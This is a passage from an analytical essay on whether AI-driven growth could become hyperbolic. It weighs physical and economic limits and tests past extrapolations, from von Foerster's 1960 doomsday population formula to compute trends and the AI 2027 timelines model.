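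Researchers can sometimes redesign a process to avoid its slowest step. Unlike an LSTM, for example, a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which made it much easier to spread training over many chips. It is harder to speed up the construction of a power station or a chip factory this way. A bottleneck would end the acceleration if it were fixed, but would only delay it if researchers could eventually automate or design around it.

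Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Chips now have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains in performance.

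This depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Jones's equation with AI researchers avoids the problem because it measures efficiency instead of intelligence. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers of the same ability. The equation doesn't show whether more of these researchers could solve problems that a smaller number could not, so an explosion in efficiency would not necessarily cause an explosion in intelligence.

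### Transistor size

Thorstad's remaining objection is that growth runs into physical limits. Shrinking transistors has driven much of the progress in chips, but transistors cannot become much smaller than an atom. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this limit will stop GPU progress, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores can explain nearly all the growth in these GPUs' speed.

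Epoch AI extended both trends and added two limits. It assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and will probably stop at a somewhat larger size. Designers could then still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors per core, until they reached roughly the smallest number that has worked in the past. The median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033. In this projection, speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32.

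The A100 of 2020 reached about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the forecast limit leaves room for chips 5 to 50 times faster, or between two and six doublings. But the forecast leaves out tensor cores, and the H100 already performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with them in FP16. It also leaves out chips with stacked layers of circuits and any technology that might replace today's transistors. Reaching the limit would therefore end one line of progress. This would delay progress in computing as a whole if a successor arrived, and slow down the loop if none did.

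A broader ceiling could be much higher and still end hyperbolic growth before its singularity. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by Cotra that the price of computation will level off after falling about a millionfold. At one doubling every 2.5 years, price-performance would take until about 2070 to improve that much. A hyperbola with B = 0.1 and a singularity in 2053 would have been almost impossible to distinguish from this exponential between 2013 and 2021, but it would reach the same improvement by 2045. If the price then leveled off, the hyperbola would stop fitting after 25 years, eight years before its singularity.

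### Energy

Physics limits how efficient ordinary circuits can become, but current chips are still some way from that limit. At room temperature, such a circuit must use at least 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at top speed it uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per FP16 operation, about 240 million times that minimum. The possible improvement is much smaller than this ratio, because each operation erases many bits and circuits need a margin to work reliably.

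The electricity supply is a nearer constraint. A training run the size of Grok 4's, on H100s at 40% of their top speed, would use about 0.25 terawatt-hours for the chips alone. If the computation in the largest run grew fivefold a year and the energy per operation fell by 30% a year, the energy for one run would grow 3.5-fold a year. Around 2035 it would reach roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours, the world's current annual electricity use.

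At the same rate of growth, building enough power stations to double the world's electricity supply would postpone that date by just over six months. Algorithms could keep improving on a fixed amount of energy, so the electricity limit stops the growth in training compute but not necessarily a feedback loop driven by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### The share of the economy spent on training

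Money would run short at about the same time. In a projection from 2022, Epoch AI considered how long training compute could keep doubling every six months before its cost outgrew the economy. The answer depended mainly on how fast computation became cheaper:

| Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | How much longer the six-month doubling could last | Probability Epoch AI gave this scenario |
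|---|---|---|
| 12 years | About 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | About 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | About 18 years | 5% |

The two faster scenarios also assume some help from specialised chips. A 2.5-year doubling time for price-performance implies a tenfold fall in cost every 8.3 years, and the 1.7-year doubling time for recent AI chips implies the same fall every 5.6 years. Both rates are closest to the middle scenario, in which the trend ends around 2034.

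But developers have since increased their spending faster. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, one training run would cost $1 trillion, close to 1% of the world's annual output, by about 2031 rather than 2034. Once that share stopped rising, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Training compute would then grow roughly 1.5-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold, and most of the remaining growth would come from chips getting cheaper.

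This limit can move, unlike the minimum energy per operation. If AI made the whole economy grow faster, a fixed share of output would pay for ever larger training runs, and output would feed back into research through the wider economy, as in Kremer's model. This feedback would be slower than feedback inside an AI company, because new factories, power stations and businesses would first have to produce the extra output.

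## How past extrapolations turned out

The best-known hyperbolic forecast reached its date on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had published it in *Science* in November 1960, under a title that called this day "Doomsday". They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

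where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is a hyperbola with B of about 1.01. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was only 7%.

In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. To explain their formula, von Foerster and colleagues assumed that people do better in larger numbers because they can communicate and cooperate, and that the growth rate therefore rises with population.

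The exact day was never meant seriously. The fitted date had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

### World population after 1960

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with later population figures. The figures up to 2010 are averages of several estimates from Taagepera's *A world population growth model* (2014), and the 2025 figure is a UN estimate from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

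| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 8% higher |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.67 | 11% higher |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 11% higher |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.28 | 3% higher |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.02 | 14% lower |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.86 | 39% lower |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 94% lower |

For about thirty years, the formula's population predictions were, if anything, too low. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the actual population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the singularity, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed says the formula first became inaccurate in about 1993.

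Growth had departed from the hyperbola well before that. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives 1.7% for 1968, which is why population was ahead of the forecast. But the formula's growth rate keeps rising and averages 2.4% in the 1980s, when actual growth was 1.7%. Because of the early lead, the change didn't show in the size of the population for more than ten years, and anyone who checked only that would have thought the forecast was doing well.

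The cause was falling birth rates. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*), 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024 (UN figures in IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*). More people and better technology no longer led to faster population growth, because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer.

On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to the UN figure in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

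Von Foerster probably would not have been surprised. The 1960 paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the average family to just over two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes the forecast as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), and reads it as an argument that complex systems regulate themselves in ways past data cannot reveal. Still, the 1960 paper made a real claim about reliability, calculating that Napoleon could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 30 years and that someone in 1960 could predict it to within about ten.

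The predicted date of the singularity depended on which years were fitted. When Taagepera fitted a hyperbola only to the years from 400 to 1900, it matched most population estimates to within 5% and became infinite in 1980. By 1960 the real population was 28% below this curve. Von Foerster and colleagues included data from after 1900, when growth had begun to fall behind the older trend, and this helped move their singularity later, to 2026. So when the hyperbola first began to fail, the predicted date moved later without the fit looking visibly bad.

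Taagepera also proposed a curve that follows the hyperbola at first and then levels off at 10.2 billion people. It gives 8.1 billion for November 2026, about 2% too low. This is a modest success, since the curve has five constants and the forecast covered only 16 years. But the capped and uncapped curves differ by less than 0.8% before 1900, so nobody could have estimated the ceiling from the data available then.

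### The world economy

Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, has not clearly departed from a hyperbolic trend, and people still disagree about whether it ever followed one. Roodman's 2020 model adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation at every moment. These shocks affect later growth, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, it gives a B of about 0.55. Starting from 2019 output, the model projects that an infinite economy is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. It gives even odds that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

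In the May 2026 version of the paper, Roodman (2026) reports that most historical observations fall near the median of the model's predictions, between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But when fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gave about a 10% chance of an economy as large as that of 1820, which makes the Industrial Revolution somewhat unexpected. The model also doesn't fit the steady growth of recent decades well. A hyperbola without randomness, with B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, implies that the world economy would grow by almost 9% a year in 2026, about three times the usual rate.

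Roodman does not expect infinite output. If the model also includes natural resources, which growth can use up, an explosion can turn into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that the range of plausible futures is wide.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel accepted that economic growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fit the evidence at least as well.

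Much of the objection concerns the data. Nobody counted the world's population or output in ancient times, and Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative source. The estimates Taagepera collected for 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 10 million people. A curve through such figures may be smooth partly because the people who estimated them assumed smooth growth.

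Garfinkel also considered whether economic history could be three exponentials, one each for hunting and gathering, farming and industry, or three S-curves, each starting with a breakthrough. Garfinkel thought premodern growth was most likely irregular, with a rough limit on its speed in each era. Radiocarbon studies give some support to the idea of separate jumps, because they suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

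In reply, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to output. Rejecting that value does not rule out a singularity, because any positive B leads to one if it stays constant. Roodman's own estimate of B is only 0.55.

Roodman also argued that "fits at least as well" means little without a statement of how the errors behave. If the errors can take any form, every curve fits, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. A wrong curve usually misses in the same direction for many years in a row. Roodman granted that separate jumps were quite plausible, but noted that they do not rule out an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated from earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles within days or weeks.

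The point about B is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection about data. If a record contains one large, well-documented acceleration, the estimate of B will be positive whether the acceleration was a single event or part of a longer trend. Only the earlier data could separate these explanations, and they are the worst data in the series. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past. That seems fair, but an ambiguous fit is a weak basis for predicting a date such as 2047.

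### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Exponential forecasts can also fail badly. When OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time in 2018, it warned against feeling sure that the trend would end in the short term, but did not predict how long it would last.

Six more years at that pace would have meant 21 doublings, or growth of about 2.4 million times by 2024. Epoch AI measured growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which comes to about 4,800 times over the same six years. The extrapolation was therefore too high by a factor of roughly 500.

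The starting point makes little difference to this conclusion. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying that by 2.4 million gives about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 300 times Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of late 2023.

Cost alone made the trend unlikely to last. Even if each dollar had bought 1.75 times more computation than the year before, the largest run on that trend would have cost about 80,000 times as much in 2024 as in 2018. The hardware for such runs cost a few million dollars in 2018, so it would have cost hundreds of billions by 2024.

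### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

A slower exponential was much more accurate. Epoch AI calculated that fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the same growth rate gives 4 × 10^25, against an estimated 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI made this calculation in 2024 with a growth rate taken from data that included both models, so it was not a forecast. The two growth rates based only on data up to June 2020, 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, give about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The first is too low and the second too high, each by a factor of about three, which is a respectable result for a forecast almost three years ahead. The result is hard to score precisely because GPT-4's training compute is uncertain.

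Grok 4 is a better test because xAI released it more than a year after Epoch AI's data ended. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from GPT-3, it would have reached 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26. The projection was less accurate over the following year, as no larger training run became known.

Epoch AI's good projection and OpenAI's bad one used the same kind of curve. Epoch AI's rate came from hundreds of models over 14 years and stayed similar when the sample changed, whereas OpenAI's came from 15 systems over less than six years. A long record alone would not have been enough, because the doubling time of about two years that held until 2012 would have greatly underestimated growth over the next decade.

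### Moravec's two forecasts

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the detailed wiring of the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec used a graph of past computers to predict that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, considers the hardware forecast almost exactly right and says it came true in 2008. It was somewhat cautious by the TOP500's test, on which Japan's Earth Simulator reached about 36 trillion FLOP/s in 2002. Either way, extending an exponential for two decades worked quite well.

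The AI forecast failed. Nothing close to human-level AI existed in 2010, and AlexNet was still two years away. By 2023, a $270 graphics card could perform twice as many operations per second as Moravec's figure for the brain, so a lack of processing speed cannot explain the delay.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec had a good graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec replies that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only seven years. That would be true if the brain's speed were the right target and only its value were uncertain, but not if computers can reach that speed and still lack the necessary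 algorithms.

The same gap exists between most computing trends and forecasts of what AI will do. Even if training compute follows its trend exactly, a forecast of when AI will gain some capability can be off by decades, because it also depends on the relationship between compute and that capability, which nobody has measured.

### How errors grow with distance

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) measured the reliability of such forecasts in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using historical costs for 53 technologies. They chose a past date, estimated the trend from the preceding years and compared the resulting forecast with what happened next. They repeated this for every date and forecast length that the data allowed.

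Their model is an exponential with random shocks. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a shock, and the shocks never fade, so one good or bad year shifts every later year as well. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are independent and their size is known, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from a small error in the estimated growth rate, which adds up every year. The typical error grows with the square root of h in short-range forecasts, but in proportion to h in long-range ones.

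Suppose yearly shocks are about 20% and the forecaster has eight years of data, such as from 2013 to 2021. The typical error is a factor of 1.2 one year ahead, 2.2 eight years ahead, and 5.3 twenty years ahead. With fifty years of data, the twenty-year error would fall to a factor of 2.9. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related, which makes long forecasts even less certain.

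All of this assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes. The 500-fold error from OpenAI's trend arose because the rate did change, which no formula for random shocks would have predicted. A hyperbola is harder to extrapolate because a forecaster has to estimate the strength of the acceleration as well as the current rate. Small errors in either can move the predicted singularity by decades, as when population data from after 1900 changed the date from 1980 to 2026.

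### The AI 2027 timelines model

A recent hyperbolic forecast concerns AI that writes software. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has companies developing a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI can do any programming task the best engineers at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the supporting models, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for such a system. It gave substantial weight to a superexponential option, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

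If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The option is a hyperbola, with B of about 0.15, although it sounds like a mild adjustment to an exponential.

In June 2025, a forum contributor called titotal criticised the model, objecting in part that the starting point hardly matters, and showed this by entering absurdly short time horizons. The first n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9^n) months. With D at 4.5, going from a 15-minute horizon to one working month takes 9.4 doublings and 28 months. If AI models started with a horizon a thousand times shorter, at less than a second, they would need ten more doublings, but these would add only 11 months, compared with 45 under exponential growth.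 The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

titotal also found that the model fitted METR's earlier data poorly when run backwards, that the argument for shrinking doubling times was thin, and that a widely shared graph did not come from the model. The authors accepted part of this. They said that the graph showed a simplified version and that it was reasonable to judge them by it. They also corrected an error in how the model handled the effect of AI on the speed of research. The corrected version matched the past much better, though it predicted GPT-5 slightly worse.

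They kept the superexponential option. Their main argument is that an AI able to do everything people can do has no limit on the length of task it can complete, so its time horizon is infinite, and the growth of horizons must accelerate if AI is to reach that point at a finite date. It may also take fewer new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. These are fair reasons to expect acceleration at some stage, but they don't justify the figure of 10% or a start date of 2025.

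Progress soon fell behind the public graph, which showed models completing four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2025. That August, GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks at that reliability, and no model that METR tested came close to four hours before the year ended. In the scenario, AI models also solved 85% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench benchmark by the summer of 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

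In early December 2026, the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027, is still three months away. That date looks too early, at least for Google, where people still had a hand in most code changes in October. But METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, the kind of acceleration that is consistent with the model's forecast.

We cannot yet tell from time horizons whether the superexponential option was right. If an exponential and a hyperbola both start in early 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the hyperbola is only about 20% higher after one year, while the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released at about that point, spans a factor of 12. The hyperbola is 3.7 times as high after two years, in early 2027, and about 150 times as high after three. Measurements in 2027 should therefore be much more informative, if METR can still find long enough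 tasks.
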